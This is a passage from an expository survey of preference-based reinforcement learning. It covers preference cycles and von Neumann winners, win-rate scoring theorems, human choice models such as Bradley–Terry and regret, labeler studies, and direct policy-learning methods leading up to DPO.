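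Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that such cycles can occur in a Markov decision process with a hidden reward function and a labeler who always picks the trajectory with the higher return. Majority comparisons therefore may not identify a unique best policy. They also showed that a majority can favour the policy with the lower average return. In their example, one policy earns a return of 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, while another always earns 0.01. The first policy earns ten times as much on average but loses 90 per cent of its comparisons.

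More labels would not help, because a perfectly reliable labeler reveals only the order of the returns, not the size of the gaps between them. If the safe policy always earned 0.2 instead of 0.01, it would have the higher average return, but the labeler would make the same choices, because 0.2 also lies between 0 and 1. Occasional inconsistency can give information about the gaps if labelers contradict themselves more often when two trajectories are close in value.

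To restore a unique winner, Xu and colleagues assume that when two policies are compared, the one with the higher average return wins more than half the time, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in average return. This holds, for example, if the probability of choosing a trajectory rises linearly with its advantage in return. It also holds when the environment and policies are deterministic, because each policy then produces only one trajectory from a given start, so ranking the trajectories ranks the policies. Under this assumption, their algorithm can work backwards from the last step, holding a contest between the available actions in each state. Much of the result comes from the assumption itself, which rules out both the cycle and the risky policy's defeat.

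### Conditions for a best policy

In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) start from preferences between probability distributions over trajectories. For example, a labeler would compare an equal chance of trajectories 2, 4 and 9 with an equal chance of 1, 6 and 8. A *total preorder* is a ranking that covers every such distribution, allows ties and contains no cycles. The researchers call a policy optimal if no other policy leads to a better distribution from any situation that can arise.

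A total preorder doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. A counterexample is a game in which an agent decides twice whether to press a button. A light starts green, and after each decision it comes up red or green with equal probability. The labeler wants as few presses as possible, unless it is certain that the agent didn't press the first time and the light then came up green, in which case the labeler wants as many presses as possible.

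At the start, the next colour is uncertain, so the best plan is never to press. But once the agent has held back and seen a green light, it does better by pressing. No policy can do both, so none is optimal if an optimal policy must be best in every situation. If the labeler judged plans only from the start, never pressing would be the best policy.

The labeler's ranking lacks *consistency*. Consistency requires that if distribution B is at least as good as A, then a gamble between B and some third distribution C is at least as good as the same gamble with A in place of B. In the button game, adding a chance of a red light reverses the labeler's preference between pressing and not pressing.

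Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that any total preorder satisfying consistency has an optimal policy when there are finitely many observations, actions and steps. Their proof constructs a deterministic optimal policy by choosing the best action for every situation at the last step, then the best action at the step before given those later choices, and so on back to the start. Consistency ensures that improving a later part of the policy never makes the whole policy worse.

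The theorem doesn't require a reward function. Suppose a doctor ranks treatments by the risk of death and considers toxicity only when two risks are exactly equal. This ranking satisfies the theorem's conditions, so an optimal policy exists, even though the ranking can't be written as a sum of rewards because it amounts to an infinite penalty for death.

However, the theorem doesn't apply to majority comparisons, because the contests between the three roads form a cycle and so aren't a preorder. A labeler who ranked the distributions might well have a favourite road, but you can't tell which one from a ranking of single trajectories. To a labeler who thinks trajectory 9 is vastly better than the rest, the coast road looks best. To another, who thinks each trajectory on the valley road is only slightly worse than the next one up in the ranking, the valley road may look best, even though both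 labelers would give the same answer to every comparison between two trajectories.

### Answering a cycle with a lottery

The three roads are like rock, paper and scissors, and the usual solution to such a game in game theory is to randomise. Weng describes a *mixed policy*, which draws one policy at random at the start and then follows it, whereas an ordinary randomised policy makes a new draw for each action. The minimax theorem guarantees that an optimal mixed policy exists. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, credit this solution to Gilbert and colleagues, who in 2015 treated it as a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In 2016 Gilbert and colleagues added a learning algorithm that finds the mixture without a model of the environment.

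For the three roads, the equilibrium is to choose each road with probability ⅓. This lottery wins half the time against the coast road, since (1/2 + 4/9 + 5/9) / 3 = 1/2, and also against the hill road and the valley road. If the tunnel opens, the lottery wins half the time against it too and remains an equilibrium, whereas under the Copeland rule the choice would switch to the hill road.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) calls such a policy a *von Neumann winner*. It always exists and wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy, with ties counted as half. This guarantee is modest. The lottery between the roads never does better than a draw against any one of them, and its average rank is 5, the same as each road's. Protection against every opponent is valuable in a competition, where Weng considers probabilistic dominance particularly suitable.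 A delivery company has a less obvious reason to want it, since no rival is trying to exploit its choice of road.

If a hidden reward explains the labeler's choices and the environment is deterministic, the von Neumann winner is the ordinary optimal policy. If outcomes are random, the two can differ. Of Xu and colleagues' two policies, one risky and one safe, the von Neumann winner is always the safe one, even when it earns only a tenth as much on average.

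Finding an equilibrium can also be difficult, and Xu and colleagues did not attempt it because it usually involves an exponential number of policies. Wang and colleagues later found an efficient method for environments with a limited number of states and actions, where the labeler judges only the final state of each trajectory. Two copies of a learning algorithm act in separate copies of the environment, and the labeler compares their final states. The winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser 0. Over many rounds, their play approaches an equilibrium. Halving the permitted error requires about four times as many comparisons.

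Munos and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2023 under the name Nash learning from human feedback. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) describes it as a zero-sum game in which a model and its opponent are each trained to raise their own win rate, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Zhang and Ranganath doubt that the game has to be zero-sum, because meeting people's preferences is not inherently a contest.

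### Win rate as the only measure

Zhang and Ranganath also ask how to score a model when the only information comes from comparisons. Their setting has a distribution of prompts, a model and an opponent that respond to the same prompts, and a labeler who prefers one response to the other with some probability. They impose two conditions on the score.

*Preference consistency* covers the simplest case, where there is one prompt and the model and its opponent each give one response. The score must then be a strictly increasing function h of the probability that the labeler prefers the model's response. Without this condition, a model could score highly even if it always gave the worse response.

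*Prevalence consistency* requires each case to count in proportion to how often it occurs. If a model behaves like model 1 70 per cent of the time and like model 2 the rest of the time, its score must be 0.7 times model 1's score plus 0.3 times model 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that a score meets both conditions if and only if it has the form

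score = E[ h( Pr(y ≻ y₀ | x) ) ],

where the average runs over prompts x, the model's responses y and the opponent's responses y₀. With a finite number of responses, it is easy to see why. Any model is a mixture of models that always give the same response, and the same is true of the opponent and the prompts. Prevalence consistency therefore reduces every score to an average over single cases, and preference consistency fixes the score in each case.

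If h leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate. Other choices of h can reverse a ranking. Suppose every response from a steady model has a 60 per cent chance of beating the opponent, while half the responses from an erratic model have a 95 per cent chance and the other half have a 20 per cent chance. The steady model has the higher win rate, 60 per cent against 57.5. If h is the logarithm of the odds, the erratic model scores higher, 0.78 against 0.41, because the logarithm gives extra weight to probabilities near 0 and 1. The theorem doesn't determine which h to use. Zhang and Ranganath tried three versions in experiments with a language model and found that none was consistently best.

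The choice of opponent matters just as much, because it can decide which policy comes first. Of the three roads, the valley road has the highest win rate against the coast road, the coast road has the highest against the hill road, and the hill road has the highest against the valley road. Fixing the opponent removes the cycle by giving every policy a single score, but a reported win rate means little unless the opponent is named.

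### When the Bradley–Terry model holds

The Bradley–Terry model removes much of this dependence for a language model. It gives each response a score, and the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. This restricts the probabilities as well as the order. If labelers prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time and B to C 70 per cent of the time, they must prefer A to C about 78 per cent of the time. Zhang and Ranganath show that under this model a single policy, which always gives the response with the highest score, maximises every version of the win rate against every opponent. The average reward that standard two-stage methods maximise is then also a form of win rate, with the log odds as h.

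Their result requires a model that can give the highest-scoring response every time. When outcomes are random, the versions can disagree even if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Suppose one route has a return of 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, and another always has a return of 1. If choices follow the logistic function of the difference in return, the risky route wins only about 42 per cent of its comparisons, so the ordinary win rate favours the safe route. But the risky route's average log-odds of winning equal the difference in average return, 2 − 1 = 1, so the average log-odds favour the risky route. For a robot in an unpredictable environment, the choice of h can therefore still affect which policy is best.

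### How much the two conditions assume

Preference consistency is hard to reject in the single case it covers, but it means the score can depend only on how often labelers prefer a response, not on how much better it is. Suppose labelers always reject both a medical answer with a spelling mistake and one that recommends a lethal dose. Both answers have a win probability of zero, so both receive h(0). A model that recommends the lethal dose once in a thousand answers then scores the same as an otherwise identical model that makes the spelling mistake once in a thousand.

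There is also a good argument for prevalence consistency. A score based on a fixed set of recorded responses may reflect answers the model hardly ever gives, which is one reason a better training loss need not mean a better win rate. But the condition requires a plain average over the model's actual frequencies, so a rule can use those frequencies and still violate it. For example, a hospital might want to reject any model that recommends a lethal dose more than once in a million answers, however good its other answers are. This rule violates the condition because a small change in frequency can make an acceptable model unacceptable.

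Colaço Carr and colleagues give a related example, in which the labeler ranks every distribution with some chance of an unacceptable event below every distribution with none. This ranking meets their conditions for an optimal policy to exist, but no average of the kind that Zhang and Ranganath require can represent it, so the theorem does not cover it.

The search for a von Neumann winner also involves a score of this kind: a policy's win rate against its worst opponent. Each of the three roads scores 4/9, its win rate against the road that beats it, while the equal lottery between them scores 1/2. Prevalence consistency would require the lottery to score 4/9 as well. Win rate still describes each contest within the game, but the lottery is preferred because of its worst case, not its average against a fixed opponent.

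Zhang and Ranganath's claim is more persuasive because they limit it to what comparison data alone can support. Someone who wants lethal advice to count for more than a spelling mistake has to specify which answers are lethal, and a labeler's choice between two responses does not contain that information.

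## What a labeler's choice is taken to reveal

A recorded comparison contains two trajectories and the labeler's choice between them. To infer anything more, such as how much better the preferred trajectory was or what the labeler liked about it, an algorithm needs a *choice model*, a formula for the probability that a labeler with given goals picks one trajectory over another.

In a two-stage method, the algorithm looks for the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable, so it minimises

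loss = −Σ log Pr(preferred ≻ rejected),

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. Knox and colleagues point out that this loss has no definite value until somebody specifies the probability. A reward function gives the points for each move, but people could turn points into choices in many ways.

Methods without a reward function also need a choice model, although it can be a weak one. Counting wins, for example, makes sense only if labelers pick the better trajectory more than half the time. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) argues that this assumption is enough to recover a labeler's preferences if every possible pair comes up infinitely often. Real datasets often contain only one label per pair, so an algorithm needs a more specific formula to combine evidence from different pairs.

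### From scores to probabilities

The most common formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score u:

Pr(A ≻ B) = exp(u_A) / ( exp(u_A) + exp(u_B) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)) ).

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a counterpart based on the normal distribution in 1927. In Thurstone's account, a person's impression of an option varies at random around its true score, and the person picks whichever option makes the better impression at that moment. If the impressions are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, then

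Pr(A ≻ B) = Φ( (u_A − u_B) / (σ√2) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

Both formulas have strong implications for choices that nobody has observed. In the earlier example, the preferences were 60 per cent for A over B and 70 per cent for B over C. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds (1.5 × 2.33 ≈ 3.5), which implies a preference of about 78 per cent for A over C. Thurstone's formula also gives 78 per cent. The two differ more when choices are nearly unanimous. If A beats B and B beats C 90 per cent of the time each, C would beat A in 1.2 per cent of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model and 0.5 per cent under Thurstone's.

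A labeler's choices can be sensible without fitting either formula. Someone who picks A over C 72 per cent of the time ranks the options consistently, and prefers A to C more reliably than A to B or B to C, but no Bradley–Terry scores reproduce all three percentages.

Doubling every score raises the 60 per cent to 69 per cent. That increase could mean that the labeler cares more or makes fewer mistakes, and an algorithm can't distinguish the two. This matters little for a single labeler, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are best.

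### What the score might measure

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't specify what the score measures. For a chatbot's finished answer, it can simply be the quality of the answer. A clip of a car that stops halfway to its destination is harder to score, because the labeler may or may not consider what happens next. Researchers have proposed at least five scores for a segment that starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_T:

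| Score | Formula | What the labeler judges |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) | Rewards within the segment |
| Regret (lower is better) | Σ [ V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) ] | Quality of each decision |
| Change in expected return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V\*(s_T) − V\*(s₀) | How much the agent's prospects improved |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T) | Rewards so far, plus those the labeler expects |
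| Belief-based score | Σ A_b(sₜ, aₜ) | Decisions, given what the labeler thinks the agent can do |

V\* is the value of a state under the best policy, and Q\* is the expected return from taking an action and then following the best policy. V without an asterisk is the labeler's estimate, which may be wrong. A_b is the advantage of an action if the agent otherwise follows b, the policy the labeler imagines it has. Each score usually goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, with regret negated.

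Partial return has been the usual model of labelers' choices since Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017. Knox and colleagues proposed regret in 2022, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes the two as the mainstream models.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a car that can collect coins or head for its destination. To add some numbers, suppose the destination is five cells ahead and a coin lies three cells behind. In one segment the car drives three cells forward, and in the other it drives three cells back and reaches the coin. With the rewards from the delivery task, the forward segment has a partial return of −3 and the backward one −2, because the coin cancels the penalty for one move. A labeler who judged by partial return would pick the backward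 segment 73 per cent of the time.

The car that drove back is now eight cells from the destination, where the best possible return is 43. The car that drove forward is two cells away, where the best possible return is 49. It was 46 where both cars started. The change in expected return is therefore −3 + 49 − 46 = 0 for driving forward and −2 + 43 − 46 = −5 for driving back. A labeler who judged by this change would pick the forward segment more than 99 per cent of the time.

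Regret gives the same result here. When moves always succeed, the regret of one move is V\*(sₜ) − r(sₜ, aₜ) − V\*(sₜ₊₁). Summing the regrets over a segment cancels the values of the intermediate states and leaves the negative of the change in expected return.

If two segments also start in the same state and run to the end of the task, regret and partial return lead to the same choices. The distinctions therefore matter little for a chatbot that gives a single answer, the setting in which most developers use comparisons. They may matter more when a labeler judges an unfinished chain of reasoning. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge a partial trajectory by imagining how it will continue, so their preference can reverse if they expect it to go badly.

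### Lucky outcomes and good decisions

Regret and change in expected return differ when outcomes are random. In another example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a car that enters a tunnel comes out of another one at random. Suppose the car is four cells from its destination, where the best possible return is 47. One exit is a single cell from the destination and gives a return of 50, another is nine cells away and gives 42, and the third has a sheep standing at it and gives −50. The move into the tunnel subtracts 1 from the return, so entering gives 13 on average, and the car should stay on the road.

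A labeler then compares one move along the road with a move into the tunnel after which the car happens to come out beside the destination. Both segments have a partial return of −1, so a labeler who judged by partial return would choose at random. The change in expected return is 0 for the road and −1 + 50 − 47 = 2 for the tunnel, so a labeler who judged by that change would pick the tunnel 88 per cent of the time. The regret is 0 for the road and 47 − 13 = 34 for the tunnel, and the tunnel's regret would be the same if the car had hit the sheep. A labeler who judged by regret would almost always pick the road.

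The lucky tunnel drive resembles buying a winning lottery ticket, which is Knox and colleagues' example of a poor decision with a lucky outcome. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training and interface design influence which one they judge.

### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked which model would let an algorithm learn the most if people followed it exactly. They call a choice model *identifiable* if one could always determine which policies are optimal from unlimited comparisons that follow the model and cover every pair of segments of a given length.

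The regret model is provably identifiable. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise. With unlimited data, the labeler's comparisons rank the segments, and those at the top are exactly the ones with zero regret. Every action in these segments is optimal for its state, so the ranking reveals all the optimal actions, which determine the optimal policies. The proof holds whether or not the labeler makes random errors, as long as they choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time.

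Partial return can fail this test in three ways. First, if labelers never make errors, their choices reveal only the order of the returns, as with Xu and colleagues' risky and safe policies. An algorithm then can't tell whether a gamble is worth taking. Choices based on regret would reveal this, because the labeler would be judging the gamble rather than its result.

A second failure can occur even if labelers make errors. Changing the reward for each move from −1 to +1 adds 2 points per move, so two three-move segments both gain 6 points and the labeler's choice between them stays the same. But the best policy changes, because a car that earns a point for every move does best by never arriving. Comparisons can correct this if one of the two segments reaches the destination early. If each segment is a single action, partial return contains no information about how heavily the labeler discounts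 later rewards.

The theorem is a good reason to want people to judge by regret, but it doesn't show that they do. Judging by regret also requires the labeler to recognise optimal actions. *SP3O* (2026), which presents a method for learning from segments without a reward model, identifies this as the regret model's main assumption. It proposes a score between partial return and regret that requires less knowledge, some of which labelers can gain by watching the segments.

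### Which score fits people better

To find out how people choose, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They explained the delivery task's rewards as sums of money, let the subjects drive the car, and asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of segments. They excluded anyone who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

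The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret therefore gave the choices people made a typical probability of about 57 per cent, while partial return gave them 54 per cent. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

A second test supports the idea that people consider more than the rewards in a segment. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment that ended in a more promising position relative to its start (rank correlation of about 0.3).

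The researchers also learned reward functions from the comparisons and checked the resulting policies. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the partial return model. With 180 or more, both always did, but partial return reached that level only with a second batch of comparisons that the researchers had collected solely to improve its results. Without that batch, it did worse than a policy that moved at random.

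The study used one small task in which moves always succeeded, so it can't show whether people judge decisions or outcomes. It has still influenced how others simulate labelers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) generates its artificial labels from the change in expected return, on the grounds that labels based on partial return do not match human judgements.

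### Mistaken beliefs about the world

Regret uses the true value of each state, which a labeler may not know. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. In one segment, the robot moves to the left edge and incurs a penalty of 1, and in another it moves towards the treasure on the right and incurs a penalty of 2. A labeler who wrongly believes the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right might prefer the first segment. If the algorithm uses the real map and is designed on the assumption that the labeler knows it too, it will infer that the labeler finds something rewarding at the left edge.

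One solution is to learn two functions, the reward r and the labeler's estimate of future reward V. The labeler's mistaken belief about the map goes into V. The algorithm then discards V and trains the robot on r alone, using the information it has about the real map. Similarly, a chess spectator may favour clips in which a player captures the queen only because the spectator expects the capture to lead to a win. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model and distinguishes realised from anticipated rewards.

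Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two conditions. First, some reward function must represent the labeler's preferences between complete, endless futures. Second, the labeler must prefer one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, and must believe that a segment's effects on the future eventually fade. Under these conditions, some pair of functions r and V explains the choices, and the r in any such pair represents the labeler's goals.

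The method can need a lot of data. In a simulation on a grid of 25 cells, two artificial labelers had the same goal, but one believed the robot could pass through the walls. The algorithm recovered the shared reward function from either labeler's choices but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At four seconds each, that is almost 17 hours of labeling. Comparing segments that end in the same state speeds up learning, because the two V terms cancel.

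It is also fairly safe to assume that a labeler judges by bootstrapped return, even if the assumption is wrong. A labeler who judges by partial return is one for whom V is zero everywhere, so the algorithm still recovers the right rewards. Assuming partial return, however, can produce the wrong rewards if the labeler thinks ahead. Bootstrapped return doesn't help if the labeler judges by regret and has a false picture of the environment, because each move's score then already contains the mistake.

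### Mistaken beliefs about the agent

A labeler who knows the environment perfectly can still misjudge how well the agent will act in it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can reach its destination by a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road inland. Suppose the cliff road takes 10 moves and returns 41, the inland road takes 20 moves and returns 31, and a fall returns −50. The cliff road is then better only if the car's chance of falling is below about 11 per cent. A labeler who judges by regret assumes perfect driving and prefers the cliff road. If the trained car drives badly, following this preference could make it fall off the cliff.

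Under the belief-based model, the labeler instead judges each action by how they expect this particular agent to behave. Dandekar and colleagues argue that the labeler should ideally have in mind the best policy that training on the available pairs can produce. They prove that if the labeler misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, the trained policy's expected return falls by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 1, the loss is at most 100, and less if the agent rarely visits that state. The proof assumes comparisons between single actions, labelers who make no random errors, and a policy that stores a separate choice for each state.

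One test of this idea used artificial labelers, a 7 × 7 grid with cliffs, and contrastive preference learning, a direct method based on regret. The agent made a certain share of its moves at random, and the labeler had a belief about that share. When no moves were random, the average return was 7.92 if the labeler knew this and 3.49 if the labeler assumed 10 per cent were. When half were random, the average return was −7.36 if the labeler knew this and −8.45 if the labeler assumed none were. At 10 per cent, however, the correct belief gave only 1.47, while wrongly assuming no random moves gave 3.11. The correct belief gave the highest return in three of the four settings, but in the two with the most random moves it was only slightly better than assuming none.

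To see whether such beliefs affect real people, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group saw a video of a self-driving car that obeyed the law and overtook safely, another saw the car drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving, but in one the car saved time by taking a risk, such as overtaking, and in the other it drove more cautiously.

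The final analysis covered 138 participants, 46 per group, who had passed attention checks, and included only answers given with extremely high confidence. Participants who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen the safe car did (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If you picked one person from each of these two groups at random, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 65 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

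A crash video might also make people more nervous about driving in general. To address this, the researchers point to written answers about which skills the car still needed to learn. GPT-4 rated the answers of those who had seen the crash as less positive about the car's safety. This suggests that the video changed beliefs about the car, but general nervousness may also have affected the choices.

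### Getting people to follow a model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make labelers' choices fit the assumed preference formula. They taught all subjects the same reward function and then tested three interventions. The first displayed each segment's partial return or regret beside it but didn't tell subjects to use the score. The second trained subjects to calculate one of the two scores and gave them feedback on practice pairs. The third changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making".

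The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the intended score, first in the control group and then in the intervention group.

| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training, same task | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, new task | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Changing the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

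Displaying the score had a large effect in groups of about 40 people, but it isn't practical because it requires the reward function that the algorithm is trying to learn. Training was effective in groups of ten when subjects then judged the same delivery task. Changing the question shifted choices significantly towards partial return but not towards regret. That experiment had nine people per group after the researchers excluded 33 of 60 subjects for failing comprehension or attention checks.

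In the new-task experiment, subjects learned a score on the delivery task and then judged a spaceship task with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second task tired people out. Subjects trained in regret did report more difficulty focusing, but they averaged only 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). The researchers also note that people already tended to follow regret, which left less room for improvement. That explanation also seems incomplete, because more than a quarter of choices did not match regret.

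The control groups also support Knox and colleagues' finding, because in all four, regret matched more choices than partial return did. Another experiment added random tunnels, so that regret and change in expected return could differ. Without any intervention, regret matched 65.9 per cent of choices and change in expected return matched 67.8 per cent. With only ten people in the group, the difference is too small to show whether people reward good decisions or good luck. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage people to judge by change in expected return, but it made their choices significantly more consistent with regret.

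### Changing the formula or changing the labeler

One argument for fitting the formula to people is that they don't have to learn anything, and they may dislike the alternative, which is being trained to follow a formula. After training on the delivery task, subjects rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average rating was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return.

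But a realistic formula can be hard to use. To calculate regret, an algorithm needs the value of every state under the best policy, and these values change each time the algorithm revises its estimate of the reward function. Knox and colleagues had to approximate them from a set of policies prepared in advance. People also differ, so a single formula will always leave some choices unexplained.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that even a perfect description of human choices might not be the best basis for learning, because another model could need less data or allow a simpler algorithm. They say their interventions change how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. Their experiments offer limited support for this, because the researchers supplied the goals and could check every answer against them. Someone who trains labelers to judge a chatbot's advice can't check their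 answers this way, and could teach them the trainer's own preferences without noticing.

Choices that fit a preference model well can still reveal too little about the reward function. Training people on partial return made their choices fit that model much better, but the reward functions learned from those choices led to near-optimal driving less often than those learned from the control group's choices. The researchers attribute this to missing pairs in which one car reaches the destination early. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind improved performance.

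The case for intervening is stronger when labelers are mistaken about facts. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labelers about the agent's known limitations and regularly showing them what the current policy does. They consider this manipulation if the clips are not representative. Hiding the agent's crashes would also change people's choices but would make the labels less reliable.

Researchers could also ask more than one question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of comparisons for different models. In the case of a lottery, labelers who judge outcomes can reveal that winning is better than losing, while those who judge decisions can reveal that buying the ticket was a mistake. An algorithm could learn from both sets if it knew which question each labeler had answered.

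## Training a policy directly on comparisons

In a two-stage method, the scores in the choice model come from a reward function, which the algorithm learns before it trains a policy. A direct method takes the scores from the policy itself and adjusts the policy until the recorded choices are as probable as possible:

loss = −Σ log F( S(τ⁺) − S(τ⁻) ).

Here τ⁺ is the preferred trajectory, τ⁻ is the rejected one, and S(τ) is the score the policy gives a trajectory. F, usually the logistic function, turns a difference in scores into a probability. The designer's main decision is the choice of S. Wirth and colleagues use the raw probability of the trajectory, without F. Others have used the distance between the trajectory and what the policy would have done, or the log probabilities of the trajectory's actions.

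### Scoring by distance

Wilson and colleagues assume that the labeler has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever clip looks more like it. For a candidate policy with parameters θ, let d(τ, θ) be the average distance between the clip τ and the clips the candidate produces from the same starting state. The distance between two clips is the sum, over all steps, of the differences between their states and between their actions. If the candidate is the labeler's target, then

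Pr(τ₁ ≻ τ₂ | θ) = Φ( ( d(τ₂, θ) − d(τ₁, θ) ) / σ ),

where σ determines how often the labeler makes mistakes.

Suppose the labeler prefers a clip in which the delivery car drives right three times to one in which it goes left and then right twice. For simplicity, we count only the distance between the cars' positions, in cells. A candidate that always drives right is 0 from the preferred clip and 6 from the rejected one, so with σ = 4 the labeler's choice has a probability of 93 per cent. For a candidate that always drives left, the distances are 12 and 6, and the probability is 7 per cent. A candidate that drives right twice and then up never produces the preferred clip, but it comes close, and the probability is 84 per cent.

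Bayes' rule combines the comparisons:

P(θ | ζ) ∝ P(θ) × Pr(choice 1 | θ) × Pr(choice 2 | θ) × … × Pr(choice N | θ).

P(θ) is a bell-shaped prior that favours small parameters. If the first two candidates are equally plausible under the prior, this one comparison makes driving right about 14 times as plausible as driving left.

The resulting distribution has no simple formula, so the algorithm samples from it with Hybrid Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient to move through the parameter space towards more plausible regions. To estimate the gradient, the algorithm runs each candidate policy in a simulator. It then uses the sampled policies to choose the next pair of clips, asks the labeler to compare them, adds the answer to the data and samples again. At the end, it keeps the most plausible policy it has sampled.

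Wilson and colleagues tried two ways of choosing pairs. In the first, they drew two policies from the current distribution and asked about their clips if the policies behaved differently enough. In the second, they generated many possible pairs and asked about the one whose answer they expected to change the distribution most, which took about ten times as much computing. In a task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, 50 questions chosen the second way did as well as more than 500 random ones. In a task where a two-link robot has to swing into a handstand, 25 random questions were enough, so there was little to gain from choosing them more carefully.

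The algorithm learned the target policy in all four tasks, but the simulated labeler used the same distance formula as the algorithm. The experiments therefore show that the inference works when the formula is right, but provide little evidence about whether people compare clips this way. The policies were also tiny by current standards, with 12 to 100 parameters.

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, removed the need for a simulator. Their distance measure averages the differences between the action recorded in each state of a clip and the actions the policy would take there. The algorithm only needs to query the policy in recorded states, so it can learn from old data, and the two clips can start in different states.

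With the logistic function as F, the loss depends only on the difference between the two distances, so a policy at distances of 1 and 3 from the preferred and rejected clips has the same loss as one at distances of 5 and 7. To keep the policy close to the preferred behaviour, An and colleagues multiply the distance from the rejected clip by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the first policy's margin is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and the second's is 0.5 × 7 − 5 = −1.5, so the first policy has the lower loss.

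The researchers had only 100 to 500 human comparisons per task but a much larger collection of unlabeled clips. They trained a classifier on the human comparisons to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, then used its predictions to label the rest. The classifier could give very different answers for two clips that overlapped almost completely, so they penalised it for favouring either clip in such a pair. The method avoids a reward model but still learns a separate model of the labeler. The table below gives its results on a scale where 100 represents an expert. The two-stage and true-reward columns each give the better of two variants.

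| Simulated tasks | Two-stage method | An and colleagues | Training on true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, hopping and walking | 67.8 | 78.8 | 85.1 |
| Handling a pen with a robot hand | 48.0 | 75.7 | 52.6 |
| Kitchen chores | 44.1 | 51.0 | 54.7 |

On the pen task, training on comparisons produced a better policy than training on the true rewards. An and colleagues suspect that algorithms that estimate action values struggle with a hand with 24 degrees of freedom. If so, part of the direct method's advantage comes from skipping reinforcement learning and would remain however good the learned reward was.

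Distance can also be misleading. Suppose a car is heading for a tree and can steer left (−1), go straight (0) or steer right (+1). The labeler prefers a clip of it steering left to one of it hitting the tree. A policy that steers right is 2 from the preferred action and 1 from the rejected one, while a policy that hits the tree is 1 from the preferred action and 0 from the rejected one. Both have a margin of −1, so they have the same loss. With λ = 0.5, the margin for steering right falls to −1.5 while the margin for hitting the tree stays at −1, so steering right has the higher loss.

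In *Beyond Reward*, Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023) measure distance in a learned space. A neural network compresses each trajectory into a list of numbers, and the policy learns to reproduce the trajectory from that list. The algorithm then looks for a list that is closer to those of preferred trajectories than to those of rejected ones, and runs the policy with it. Kang and colleagues argue that a list can carry more information about the task than a single reward. Whether steering left and steering right are close together in this space depends on what the network has learned.

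### The two-stage method for language models

The best-known direct method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does not use distances. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* from the two-stage method developers were already using to train language models.

In the first stage, developers fit a reward model r(x, y), which gives a number to each response y to a prompt x. They use the Bradley–Terry formula, so the loss on a pair is −log logistic( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ). In the second stage, they train the policy to maximise

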